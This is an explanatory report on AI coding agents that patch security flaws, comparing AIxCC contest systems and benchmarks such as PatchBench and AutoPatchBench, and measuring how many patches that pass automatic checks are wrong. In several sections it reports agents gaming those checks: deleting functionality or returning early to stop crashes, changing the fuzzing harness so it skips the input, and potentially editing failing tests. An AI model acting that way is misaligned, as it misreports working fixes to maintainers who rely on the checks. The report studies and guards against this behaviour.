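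Specialist teams inside an agent cost more. In an earlier test on 34 flaws, Prism and MultiRetrieval each repaired 33 and Vincent repaired all 34, though the team had improved all three agents after the organisers released these flaws. The costs listed in the report average about $1.17 per repaired flaw for Prism, $0.33 for MultiRetrieval and $0.38 for Vincent. The agents used different models, so the design explains only part of the difference. Even $1.17 is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time, so a maintainer may care more about whether the extra spending makes a wrong patch less likely.

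### Choosing among patches that pass

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes from the AIxCC final. The combinations used four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models available in February 2026. Each ran with default settings and had up to three attempts per crash, receiving the error output after each failure. Team Atlanta then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

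The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and the weakest about 36. In the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code with a model from early 2025 repaired 33. Even for the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

The team then tested whether a critic could identify the correct patches. For each flaw, it gave another model, GPT-5.3 Codex running in Copilot, between three and ten patches that had passed the checks and asked it to pick the best. The team told the model that the patches had passed and that some might still be wrong, but gave it no other guidance. It then scored each choice against the reviewers' earlier judgments.

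On flaws where at least one passing patch was wrong, the critic's choices beat every individual agent for most group sizes and tied with the best one for groups of seven and eight. Over all the flaws, the critic matched or beat the best agent in its group. Even matching it is useful, because a maintainer can't know in advance which agent will be best on a new project. Three candidates gave the best average result. One trial with eight candidates did better by one patch, but the computing cost rises in proportion to the number of candidates, and Team Atlanta gives no dollar figures.

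The team suggests that seeing the patches side by side makes a roundabout fix or a needless check easier to spot. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Each combination also ran only once, so differences of a few patches could be chance. The experiment is still the best evidence that cooperation improves correctness, because a person had checked the answers. The improvement came from comparing finished patches rather than dividing the work of writing one.

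### Errors that come from dividing the work

The model that writes a patch works only from the code it receives, so the patch can fail if the retrieval agent misses something. In one AIxCC semifinal task in nginx, the code for the fix used two data structures defined in other files. When Team Atlanta ran Aider 20 times without those definitions, only 5 patches compiled, compared with 18 when the definitions were included.

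A compiler reports a missing definition, but a patch written without information about a limit may compile and still be wrong. In a practice task the team built, a small nginx module read a feature number from a request and used it to look up one bit in a table. The existing check allowed numbers far beyond the end of the table because it confused bytes with larger units of memory. The right limit was a constant in a header file that didn't appear in the crash report. A retrieval model found the faulty function on its first search and the constant, which the resulting patch used, on its second. Without it, according to *ATLANTIS*, the patches consistently failed to compile or contained faulty logic.

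More searching doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues examined two failed runs of their multi-agent system, and in both the retrieval agent dominated, repeatedly fetching more code without settling on a location. Their single agent had similar trouble. In one failed run, it read source code 138 times, made four edits and never ran a test.

A fixed workflow can also rule out the right patch by restricting too early which functions the model can change. Xu and colleagues show a prompt for such a system, in which static analysis selects the relevant functions and the model has to return corrected versions of them. In the message program, if the analysis selects only the login handler and the copying function, the model can't add the missing check to the parsing routine and may use the incomplete check in the login handler instead.

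Martian has a similar restriction, because its first stage identifies a faulty function and its editing tool changes one function at a time. The team had to give it a separate tool for adding Java import statements, which are outside any function. In the test on 34 flaws, Martian failed on 3 of the 13 whose reference patch changed several places in the code, and on 1 of the other 21. These numbers are consistent with the restriction causing the failures, but they are too small to prove it.

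Using several independent patchers adds less variety if they make the same mistakes. In 2026, Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches among those that passed the checks, and all of them were for just 34 of the 63 flaws. If the errors had been spread at random, about 58 flaws would have had at least one. Some flaws evidently mislead many agents, as in a Wireshark task where many kept relying on a packet length that the attacker controls. When every candidate patch contains that mistake, a critic has no correct patch to choose.

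Using different models probably helps more than running the same model in different agents. In the 2026 test, changing the agent usually changed the result by only a few patches, while changing the model often made a bigger difference. One model can still produce useful variety, as the 17 flaws that three agent designs repaired with GPT-5 show. But that count includes any patch that passed the tests, so we can't tell from it whether the designs also made different mistakes about what the program should do.

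Taking the first patch that passes favors the fastest agent. According to *PatchIsland*, some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early from it, and these passed when a project had few tests. If all the agents had started together, the system would often have chosen these patches. Atlantis therefore ran the agents with the best record first and told them not to remove functionality or catch errors too broadly. The first-choice agent produced 91% of the system's successful patches in the team's tests, so the running order largely determined which agent's patches the system submitted.

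This order was fixed in advance, regardless of the flaw. Once one agent's patch had passed, a slower agent could not submit a better one. PatchIsland could later replace a submitted patch if a new one also stopped the earlier crashes, but this comparison relied on crashes and did not measure whether the new patch preserved more of the program's behaviour.

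## The automatic checks before a patch is accepted

Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed its checks, so the quality of its patches depended heavily on what those checks could detect. Team Atlanta calls patching partially verifiable because software can confirm that a patch is plausible but not that it is correct. Patching systems therefore combine several incomplete checks, usually starting with those that need the fewest resources.

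| Check | What it runs | What it catches | What passes through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The compiler, on the patched source | Syntax errors and missing definitions | Any patch that compiles | 16 seconds to 8 minutes per build in the AIxCC final |
| Original triggering input | The harness, on the reported input | Patches that leave the reported crash in place | Fixes for that one input; patches that disable a feature | Usually seconds after the build |
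| Variant inputs | The harness, on other inputs that trigger the flaw | Fixes that guard only one route to the flaw | Routes that no input takes; damage to legitimate inputs | Seconds per input, plus the fuzzing that finds them |
| Project tests | The project's own test suite | Damage to behaviour that a test covers | Damage to everything else | Seconds to hours, sometimes with a separate build |
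| Fuzzing after the patch | The harness, on newly generated inputs | Crashes that the fuzzer reaches quickly | Rare crashes; wrong results without a crash | As long as the system allows |
| Differential testing | Two versions of the program, on the same inputs | Differences in their results | Errors on inputs it doesn't run | Two builds, repeated runs and work to interpret the differences |
| Model as judge | A language model, on the patch and its context | Visibly evasive or incomplete fixes | Mistakes that the judge shares with the writer | One or more model calls |

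### Building the program and replaying crashes

Every check that runs the program needs a build first, so a slow build delays them all. According to Zhang and colleagues, builds in the AIxCC final took between 16 seconds, for one Mongoose challenge, and 492 seconds, for one in Wireshark. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw. For one Wireshark flaw, the build took up most of that time and Atlantis failed to repair the flaw, although one of its agents, MultiRetrieval, repaired it when the researchers ran that agent alone.

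Team Atlanta's Atlantis and Shellphish's Artiphishell saved time by reusing compiled files from earlier builds. This can go wrong if, for example, the cache supplies an outdated file and the test runs code that the patch has already replaced. Atlantis's agents reused files while drafting patches, but the main node did its final rebuild without reusing any, so a mistake in one agent's setup was less likely to let a bad patch through.

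A replay also doesn't prove that the bug is fixed if the patch has changed the harness, because an agent can stop a crash by making the harness skip the input. Atlantis's prompts prohibited changes to the harness, the tests and any macros or flags related to fuzzing. Team Atlanta trusted the repeated tests more than these instructions.

Replaying several inputs catches many patches that pass the first one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PATCHBENCH* that it cut the pass rates of the three strongest agents they tested from above 97% to between 75% and 82%. The variety of the inputs matters more than their number. In the message program from the first section, one long status update reveals more about a patch than another hundred long login messages.

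The extra inputs must trigger the same flaw. If the system mistakenly groups two flaws together, a correct patch for one will fail on the other's inputs. The system may then reject a good patch, or lead the model to write a broader one that hides both crashes.

Atlantis and FuzzingBrain replayed one input while an agent was working on a patch and more inputs before submitting it. This saves time and keeps some inputs hidden from the model, so they test whether the patch works beyond the case in the crash report. If the patch fails on a hidden input and the system shows that input to the model for another attempt, the input is no longer a reliable test, because the next patch may only add a special case for it.

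### Running the project's tests

The project's tests are the main routine check that legitimate inputs still work. BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, was the only finalist that skipped them. But a patch often changes the part of the program that the tests cover least, because many security flaws are in code that handles malformed or unusual input. Thorough tests of that code might have exposed the flaws earlier.

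A test suite can also reject good patches. Some tests fail occasionally for unrelated reasons, so it makes sense to run the suite on the unpatched program first. Other tests may pass only if the program behaves incorrectly. Suppose a test for the message program sends a 70-byte text and checks that the program accepts it, which it does because the small overflow causes no visible harm. With a correct patch, the program would reject the message and the test would fail. A programmer would update the test, but an agent allowed to do the same could also change any other test that its patch failed. Atlantis's prompts prohibited all test edits, which is safer but means that the system would reject a few correct patches.

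### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing a patched program can find undiscovered inputs that still trigger the original flaw or that cause a crash the patch introduced. Artiphishell fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes. FuzzingBrain fuzzed for 25 seconds, and only when it had written the patch without a triggering input.

The harder a remaining flaw is to reach, the less a fuzzing run that finds nothing shows about the patch. Suppose a fuzzer needs an hour on average to find the flaw, with the same chance of success in every minute. It would have about a 15% chance of finding the flaw in ten minutes, 8% in five minutes and less than 1% in 25 seconds. Starting from inputs already known to trigger the vulnerability should improve these odds, because small changes to them are more likely to reach nearby code.

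Longer fuzzing runs are hard to fit into an automatic system. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average time to patch of 45 minutes, and an hour of fuzzing for each candidate patch would more than double that. Fuzzing takes even longer if the flaw can be reached from several harnesses or needs more than one sanitizer.

Fuzzing only for crashes favours patches that disable code, however long the fuzzer runs. If a patch makes a message parser return immediately, the fuzzer will never reach the overflow in it, and the program will look safe. A separate check is therefore needed to test whether the program still works.

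Fuzzing can also find an unrelated flaw that predates the patch. Replaying the crashing input on the unpatched program shows whether the crash is new, but not whether an old crash has the same root cause as the flaw being repaired. A system will therefore discard some correct patches if it rejects a patch after any crash, and accept some incomplete ones if it ignores every old crash.

### AutoPatchBench

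In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, an early benchmark that added fuzzing and differential testing to the usual build and replay. It contains 136 flaws that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects, each with a developer's fix. Meta kept a flaw only if fuzzing the fixed program caused no new crash. This made the benchmark more reliable but excluded cases where fuzzing hits an unrelated flaw, which a deployed system would still face.

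Meta tried the benchmark on 113 of the simpler flaws, each with a root cause confined to one function. A basic patch generator gave a model the functions in the stack trace and prompted it to rewrite one. If the patched program didn't compile or still crashed on the original input, the model received the error and tried again. Fuzzing and differential testing came after these attempts, so the model got no feedback from them.

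Across the models, about 60% of the flaws received a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash. Between 5% and 11% received one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and the differential test. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% (69 flaws) to 5.3% (6 flaws). These models are now old and the generator was deliberately simple, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They are still useful for comparing the checks, because Meta applied all the checks to the same patches.

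Meta's differential test compares the generated patch with the developer's fix. It runs both patched programs on inputs from fuzzing and uses a debugger to read arguments, return values and local variables. Because the two patches may change different functions, the test needs a point where the programs' states are comparable. It lists the chain of calls that leads to each patched function, finds the deepest function that the chains share, and compares the state in that function's caller.

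In the message program, the developer's fix might change the parsing routine, while the model's patch changes the login handler that this routine calls. The deepest shared function is the parsing routine, so the test would compare the state in its caller. Both patched versions would give the same result for a long login message but different results for a long status update.

Several details make the comparison less exact than it sounds:

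- Some values change from run to run, so the test runs each input three times and ignores the values that vary.
- It also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", because harmless differences in these fields caused false alarms.
- If both programs time out, the test treats them as equivalent.
- For some flaws, the original triggering input never reached the point of comparison in the developer's version, so there was nothing to compare.

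Security experts then reviewed 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, all written by Llama 4 Maverick.

| Experts' judgment | Passed the differential test | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |

Ten minutes of fuzzing let through 39 wrong patches. The model had produced 73 patches in all. If the 44 were all the patches that survived fuzzing, which Meta doesn't state outright, fuzzing had removed 29. The figures fit this reading, since 12 final passes out of 113 flaws is 10.6%, close to the top of the range Meta reports.

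The differential test was much stricter than the fuzzing. It rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches (82%) and none of the 5 correct ones. But 7 of the 12 patches that passed were still wrong, because so few patches were correct to begin with. Accepting all five correct patches is also only weak evidence that the test rarely rejects correct ones, since a test that wrongly rejects a quarter of them would still accept five in a row about 24% of the time.

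### The missing reference patch

Meta's differential test needs a correct fix to compare the patch against. Benchmarks can supply one because they use flaws that developers have already repaired. A new flaw has no such fix, so the test can't be used when a system patches one.

The old program is the obvious substitute. A system could run the old and new versions on the same inputs, discard the inputs that trigger a sanitizer error in the old version, and require equal results on the rest. In the message program, this would expose the patch that deletes the copy if the compared results included the stored text. It would also expose the limit of 32 if any input contained a text of 33 to 64 bytes.

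The old program's behaviour on the discarded inputs doesn't show what the patched version should do, even though these are the inputs for which the patch has to introduce new behaviour. For example, the old program overflows its buffer on a 100-byte text, but that doesn't show whether the new version should reject the text or store it in a larger buffer.

The old program can also be wrong without crashing, as with the double free in nginx from the previous section. This version of nginx should accept only one Prefer header, but the sanitizer stops the program only when a third arrives. A request with two may therefore pass through the old program without an error, as long as nothing uses the freed memory.

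| Version of nginx | Request with two Prefer headers | Request with three |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | Continues | Crashes |
| Incomplete patch, which only clears the pointer | Continues | Continues |
| Intended patch | Rejects the request | Rejects the request |

If the system discards the request with three headers and compares the versions on the request with two, only the incomplete patch gives the same result as the old program. A rule that results must stay the same would therefore choose the wrong patch.

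A person or a model can decide whether each difference belongs to the fix, but this requires knowing what the program should do, which is the information that was missing. A written specification can help, as can a second program that handles the same format. The system could also run several candidate patches on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Team Atlanta rejected voting because equivalent patches can look different as text, but comparing what the patches do would avoid that problem. Agreement would still prove little if all the candidates contained the same mistake.

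The old program is still useful for comparison. Most legitimate inputs are unrelated to the flaw, so an unexpected difference between the old and patched programs on one of them is a good reason to investigate. Shen and colleagues say that even the most thorough checks used by AIxCC teams did not compare the program's final output on harmless inputs. The teams relied on project tests to detect patches that broke legitimate behavior.

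### Using a model as a judge

A model can sometimes detect faults that the other checks miss. If a patch deletes the line that stores a message, a model that reads the function can flag that the message is no longer stored, even if the project has no test for that.

Three finalists used models in this way. Atlantis had a model assess whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned strategy, but it had no judge to choose between finished patches. Artiphishell asked a model whether each patch fixed the flaw or was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. FuzzingBrain asked similar questions, but only about patches written without a triggering input.

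If the judge is given the writer's strategy and told to check whether the patch follows it, a patch that faithfully carries out a bad strategy will pass. Giving the judge only the code and the crash report makes it easier to reach a different conclusion from the writer's, but the judge then has to diagnose the flaw again, which takes more computation and may introduce a new mistake.

A judge may also assess a patch without running it. It may accept a check that looks right but uses the wrong limit, such as 32 in the message program, unless it finds the correct limit in the protocol's documentation or elsewhere in the code. It can also reject a correct patch, for example over the style of the fix. Unlike a failed replay, a judge's rejection doesn't come with an input that proves the patch wrong.

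### Patch accuracy in the AIxCC final

The AIxCC finalists used different checks, but their results don't necessarily show which checks work best. For each team, Zhang and colleagues report how many patches counted towards its accuracy score, excluding duplicates, and what percentage were correct. The numbers of correct patches below are calculated from these figures.

| System | Correct patches | Accuracy | Triggering inputs replayed before submission | Other checks besides the build |
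|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 of 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | Project tests, model as judge, 5 minutes of fuzzing |
| Atlantis | 31 of 37 | 83.8% | All available | Project tests, model as judge |
| Buttercup | 19 of 24 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Project tests |
| BugBuster | 3 of 4 | 75.0% | All available | None |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | One | Project tests |
| RoboDuck | 20 of 63 | 31.7% | All available | Project tests |
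| FuzzingBrain | 14 of 60 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | Project tests; for patches without a triggering input, model as judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing |

Artiphishell had the most checks and the best accuracy, which is consistent with the checks working. But the accuracy of RoboDuck and Buttercup differed by almost 50 percentage points, even though their checks were similar. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used several triggering inputs, fuzzing after the patch or a step in which a model reflects on its failures. RoboDuck also used several inputs and a reflection step, so these features can't explain the whole difference.

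Part of the explanation is that RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted bursts of wrong patches on one or two challenges. If a system doesn't remove duplicates well, one repeated misunderstanding can count as many wrong patches. Both systems also submitted some patches for flaws they had never triggered, so they couldn't check those patches by replaying a crash.

The systems also patched different flaws, and Artiphishell's may have been easier than those other teams attempted. Its perfect score covers only 11 patches, and a system with a true accuracy of 80% would get 11 independent patches right about 9% of the time. Artiphishell also waited at least an hour before submitting and ranked its candidate patches by how many triggering inputs they stopped. The waiting and ranking may have contributed as much to its accuracy as the five minutes of fuzzing.

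The "all available" inputs also differ between teams. A system with a good fuzzer may have found ten inputs that trigger a flaw, while another has found one. A system with only one input to replay is more likely to submit a patch that fails on the organisers' pooled inputs. The patches also came from different models with different prompts, so they probably differed in quality before any checks.

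Measuring a check's effect requires applying it to a fixed set of patches and counting how many correct and wrong ones it rejects, as Meta did. The contest database doesn't allow this because it includes the patches teams submitted but not the ones their checks rejected.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many correct patches each system produced. RoboDuck produced 20, one more than Buttercup, but it also produced 43 wrong ones to Buttercup's 5. A maintainer would have had to find the 20 correct patches among RoboDuck's 63. In the contest, RoboDuck lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions of all kinds and finished third, 8.7 points behind Buttercup in second.

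### How much a second check adds

To illustrate what a check can do with invented numbers, suppose a system writes 1,000 patches, 60% of which are correct. A check passes 95% of the correct patches and 50% of the wrong ones. The system can then add a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, or one that always gives the same verdict as the first.

| Stage | Correct patches left | Wrong patches left | Share correct |
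|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After one check | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| After a second, independent check | about 542 | 100 | 84% |
| After a second check that repeats the first one's verdicts | 570 | 200 | 74% |

Each independent check passes 95% of correct patches and 50% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong patches by 1.9. The ratio starts at 600 to 400, or 1.5, and rises to 2.85 after one check and about 5.4 after two. Raising the share of accepted patches that are correct to 99% would take seven such checks, which together would reject about 30% of the correct patches.

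The share of accepted patches that are correct depends heavily on the share that were correct before the check. Meta's differential test was stronger than this invented check, as it let through only 18% of the wrong patches. But only 5 of the 44 patches in its sample were correct, so the test raised the correct share from 11% to 42%. A check that works well for a strong patch writer can leave mostly wrong patches when the writer is weak or the flaws are hard to fix.

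If a model can't find the right fix, more attempts mainly give it more chances to get a wrong one accepted. With a check that passes half of all wrong patches, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten independent wrong patches will pass. In Meta's trial, 44 of the 73 patches from Llama 4 Maverick passed the build and replay on the first attempt, and the other 29 passed on later attempts. Meta suggests that allowing more retries could produce better results, but passing meant only that the program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input.

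Real checks are rarely fully independent or identical. Suppose a wrong patch that has passed the first check has an 80% chance of passing the second, instead of 50%. The second check then raises accuracy only from 74% to 77%. It improves accuracy much less than an independent check would, but uses as many resources and still rejects 5% of the correct patches it sees.

The main problem with a judge that uses the same model as the writer is that it may repeat the writer's errors. If the model wrote a bad patch because it misinterpreted a length field, it may well misinterpret the field again when it reviews the patch. Taking a majority vote of three reviews would remove some random errors, but not the shared misinterpretation. A different company's model is a better choice, though it may not be fully independent, since the wrong patches in Team Atlanta's 2026 test clustered on the same flaws.

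Different kinds of checks are more likely to make different mistakes. A fuzzer can't repeat a model's misreading of the source code, and a project test written years ago doesn't depend on the diagnosis in the prompt. A judge is also more useful when the system asks it to write an input that breaks the patch. The system can run that input, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

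## How many plausible patches are correct

To measure how often plausible patches are wrong, researchers must use a stricter test than the checks the patches already passed. Three groups published such measurements in 2026. One had experts read the patches, another ran the patched programs on many more inputs, and the third used tests that maintainers had written for their own fixes. For the best agent in each study, between 33% and 39% of the plausible patches failed the stricter test.

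These percentages are shares of the plausible patches, not of all the flaws. Suppose two agents each repair 60 flaws out of 100. The first produces no patch for the other 40, so the maintainer knows which flaws still need work. The second produces a plausible but wrong patch for each of them, so the maintainer has 100 patches that look equally good and doesn't know which 40 flaws remain.

### Expert review of AIxCC patches

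Zhang and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and Atlantis's MultiRetrieval, on the 63 planted AIxCC flaws. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 whose training data ended before the organisers created the challenges. The agents received the organisers' triggering inputs, the sanitizer reports and the crash stacks. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run.

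Two experts then examined the patches that passed the build, the replay and the project's tests.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 53 | 57 |
| Judged correct | 33 | 31 |
| Judged wrong | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |

MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks and worse in the review, though the differences are too small to rank the two agents. Some of the wrong patches only suppressed the crash, and others changed the program's behaviour in ways no test covered.

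The paper describes the totals as numbers of patches, but they appear to count one result per flaw, because the 33 and 31 correct results match the numbers of flaws each agent repaired. A flaw counted as repaired if any of the three runs repaired it, so an agent that runs only once could have a higher error rate than the table suggests.

Expert review is slow. The model calls cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while checking the patches took a person-week for each agent. Experts can also disagree. For *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, two reviewers independently compared each plausible patch with the human fix. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was κ = 0.67. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

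κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer had called half of the patches correct, they would have agreed on 50% of them by chance. A κ of 0.67 would then mean that they agreed on about 83%. At that rate, two reviewers would initially disagree on about nine of Claude Code's 53 patches. They could settle these cases by discussion, but a different pair of experts might settle some of them differently.

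Atlantis and Buttercup had lower error rates in the contest, 16% and 21% respectively, but they could replay several triggering inputs and choose what to submit. Team Atlanta's 2026 test is a closer comparison because it used the same 63 flaws and also relied on expert review. About a fifth of the plausible patches from its best combination of agent and model were wrong, roughly half the rate for Claude Code with the older model.

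### How PatchBench selects its tasks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, to test agents on flaws they can't fix just by following the crash report. The researchers started with ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws and the developers' fixes, and kept a flaw only if its fix lay outside every function on the crash stack.

They also compared the call stack when the program first reaches the code that the developer changed with the call stack at the crash. They required the overlap, which is the number of functions on both stacks divided by the number on at least one, to be at most one half.

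The message program from the first section would not qualify for PatchBench, because the parsing routine that needs the check is on the crash stack. If the parsing routine instead stored the bad length and a separate routine used it later, the stack during parsing might contain `main`, `receive` and `parse`, and the stack at the crash might contain `main`, `flush` and `store`. The stacks share one of five distinct functions, an overlap of 0.2, so PatchBench could include this version.

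A model may have seen the original fixes in its training data. The researchers therefore reintroduced each flaw by reversing its fix in the newest version of the project where this worked. They then changed the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the original fix would no longer work as written.

Finally, they checked every fix by hand and removed unrelated changes to produce a reference patch. Some of the historical fixes were wrong. One, in the graphics library Skia, stopped the crash only because it changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input. The flaw remained, so a benchmark that used this commit as its reference would have compared other patches against an incorrect fix.

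### How PatchBench judges a patch

For each task, the researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. The first stage started from the known triggering input, explored nearby paths, and found a median of 33 new triggering inputs per flaw. The second searched more widely and found a median of 4. Fuzzing also produced benign inputs, which cause no sanitizer error in either the vulnerable program or the version with the reference patch.

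A task counts as solved if the agent's patched program meets four conditions:

1. It causes no sanitizer error on any of the triggering inputs.
2. It causes no sanitizer error on the benign inputs.
3. It gives the same final output as the reference version on the benign inputs.
4. It passes every unit test that the reference version passes.

These conditions leave some room for different fixes. On a triggering input, the patched program only has to avoid a sanitizer error, so it could reject an over-long message or store it in a larger buffer. On benign inputs, PatchBench compares the program's final output, while Meta's AutoPatchBench compares variables inside functions, which can differ between two correct fixes.

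Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents with web search disabled and a budget of $5 per task. Each agent received the code, the sanitizer report, one input that triggers the vulnerability, and commands for rebuilding the program and replaying that input. The table shows eight of the agents, including several that use OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

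| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all known triggering inputs | Solved | Crash-stopping patches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
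| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, solving 126 of the 213 tasks. It stopped the original crash in 207, but 81 of those patches (39%) failed a stricter check. Of these, 33 still caused a sanitizer error on another triggering input. The other 48 passed on every known triggering input but failed on benign inputs or unit tests. Replaying all the known triggering inputs would therefore have rejected 33 patches and kept 174, of which 48 (28%) were wrong.

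In 18 of those 48 cases, only the comparison of final outputs revealed a problem. This check could reject correct patches for harmless differences, but Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 patches by hand and concluded that none fixed the flaw.

The researchers manually reviewed the patches that passed the checks and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis only partly fixed the root cause. For Codex, this is about 9 of 126 patches. Counting them as wrong raises the share of its crash-stopping patches that are bad from 39% to 43%.

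How often an agent stops the original crash is a poor predictor of how often it repairs the flaw. With OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. RoboDuck's crash-stopping patches failed least often, but it also solved the fewest tasks. It often ended a run without a patch, so the patches it produced may have been for easier flaws.

### Specialised systems and larger budgets

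All three AIxCC systems solved fewer tasks than Codex, although they had access to the same model. Atlantis even had a budget of $20 per task, $5 for each of its four sub nodes.

Shen and colleagues blame part of the gap on designs made for weaker models. In Atlantis, Martian can change only one function per patch, and MultiRetrieval rewrites its whole set of changes on every attempt. Such rules may have helped earlier models, but they limit a model that can plan its own work. Buttercup failed to retrieve the relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks and produced no patch for them. RoboDuck stopped if it couldn't apply a patch or if the model ended the attempt.

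The comparison may still be a little unfair to the contest systems, because Atlantis started with only one triggering input in PatchBench, which made its final check weaker than in AIxCC. Even so, the results give a maintainer who only needs patching little reason to choose one of these systems when a general agent is available.

A larger budget barely helped. Shen and colleagues gave three agents up to $25 per task and recorded their patches at every $5.

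| Agent and model | Solved with $5 | Best result with up to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Codex reached its best result at $15. With the full $25, each agent exhausted its budget on at most 1.4% of the tasks, so the agents nearly always stopped on their own. The commands in their instructions could only rebuild the program and replay the original input, so once that input no longer caused a crash, the agents had little evidence that anything was still wrong. Money might help more if agents used it to search for inputs that break their own patches, but this experiment didn't test that.

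### Tests written by maintainers

When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test for the new behaviour. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used these tests to judge patches for 112 historical bugs in 84 projects (62 bugs in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust). They withheld the new tests from the agent and ran them on its finished patch.

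New tests written by a project's maintainers can detect a patch that stops a crash by rejecting valid input. For example, a flaw in PHP's `range()` function caused a crash on certain mixed types of input. A patch that rejects all mixed input stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it fails the maintainers' new test, which checks that a valid mixture of a number and a numeric string still works.

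The researchers compared three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the input that triggers the crash. The researchers ran each triggering input ten times to check for the crash.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes maintainers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
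|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (33%) |

The newest model was clearly better, but a third of its patches that stopped the crash were still incorrect. About 95% of all its patches passed the existing tests, so those tests would have caught few of the incorrect ones.

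Le and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the agent when it ran on Sonnet 4.0. Build and test instructions raised the share of C and C++ crashes that it stopped from 72% to 92%. But about 61% of the crash-stopping patches failed the maintainers' tests either way (11 of 18 without the instructions and 14 of 23 with them).

For Go, giving the agent the triggering input, a short, readable program, raised the number of cases in which it stopped the crash from 43 to 59. The number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30, so the share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests went up from 40% to 49%. In C and C++, where most of the inputs were raw data, providing the input changed neither how often the agent stopped the crash nor how often its patches passed the maintainers' tests. A readable triggering input seems to help an agent stop the crash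 more than it helps the agent understand what the program should do.

### Putting the rates on the same basis

The percentages above cover different kinds of patches. Zhang and colleagues' experts saw only patches that had passed the project's tests, while the other two percentages include every patch that stopped the crash. The published results allow an approximate correction for both Codex and Opus 4.7. Codex, for example, failed to stop the original crash in 6 PatchBench tasks and passed the unit tests in 191. Between 185 and 191 of its patches therefore passed both checks, and 126 of those solved the task.

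| Agent and model | Judged by | Wrong, of patches that stop the crash | Wrong, of patches that also pass the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two experts | Not reported | 38% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | PatchBench's checks | 39% | 32–34% |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.7 | Maintainers' new tests | 33% | 28–33% |

These rates are close partly by coincidence, because the flaws, models and standards all differ. The samples are also small enough that, from chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 51% for Claude Code, and from 24% to 42% for Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches. Both ranges assume that the flaws are independent, but flaws from the same project often aren't. Errors in how the researchers chose the flaws and judged the patches could matter more than chance.

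### Why the true error rate could be higher

A model may reproduce a fix from its training data, which makes it look better at repairing new flaws than it is. Suppose an agent produces 100 plausible patches, of which 30 are wrong and 25 are correct copies of published fixes. Among the 75 patches that the agent did not copy, the error rate is 40%, compared with 30% overall.

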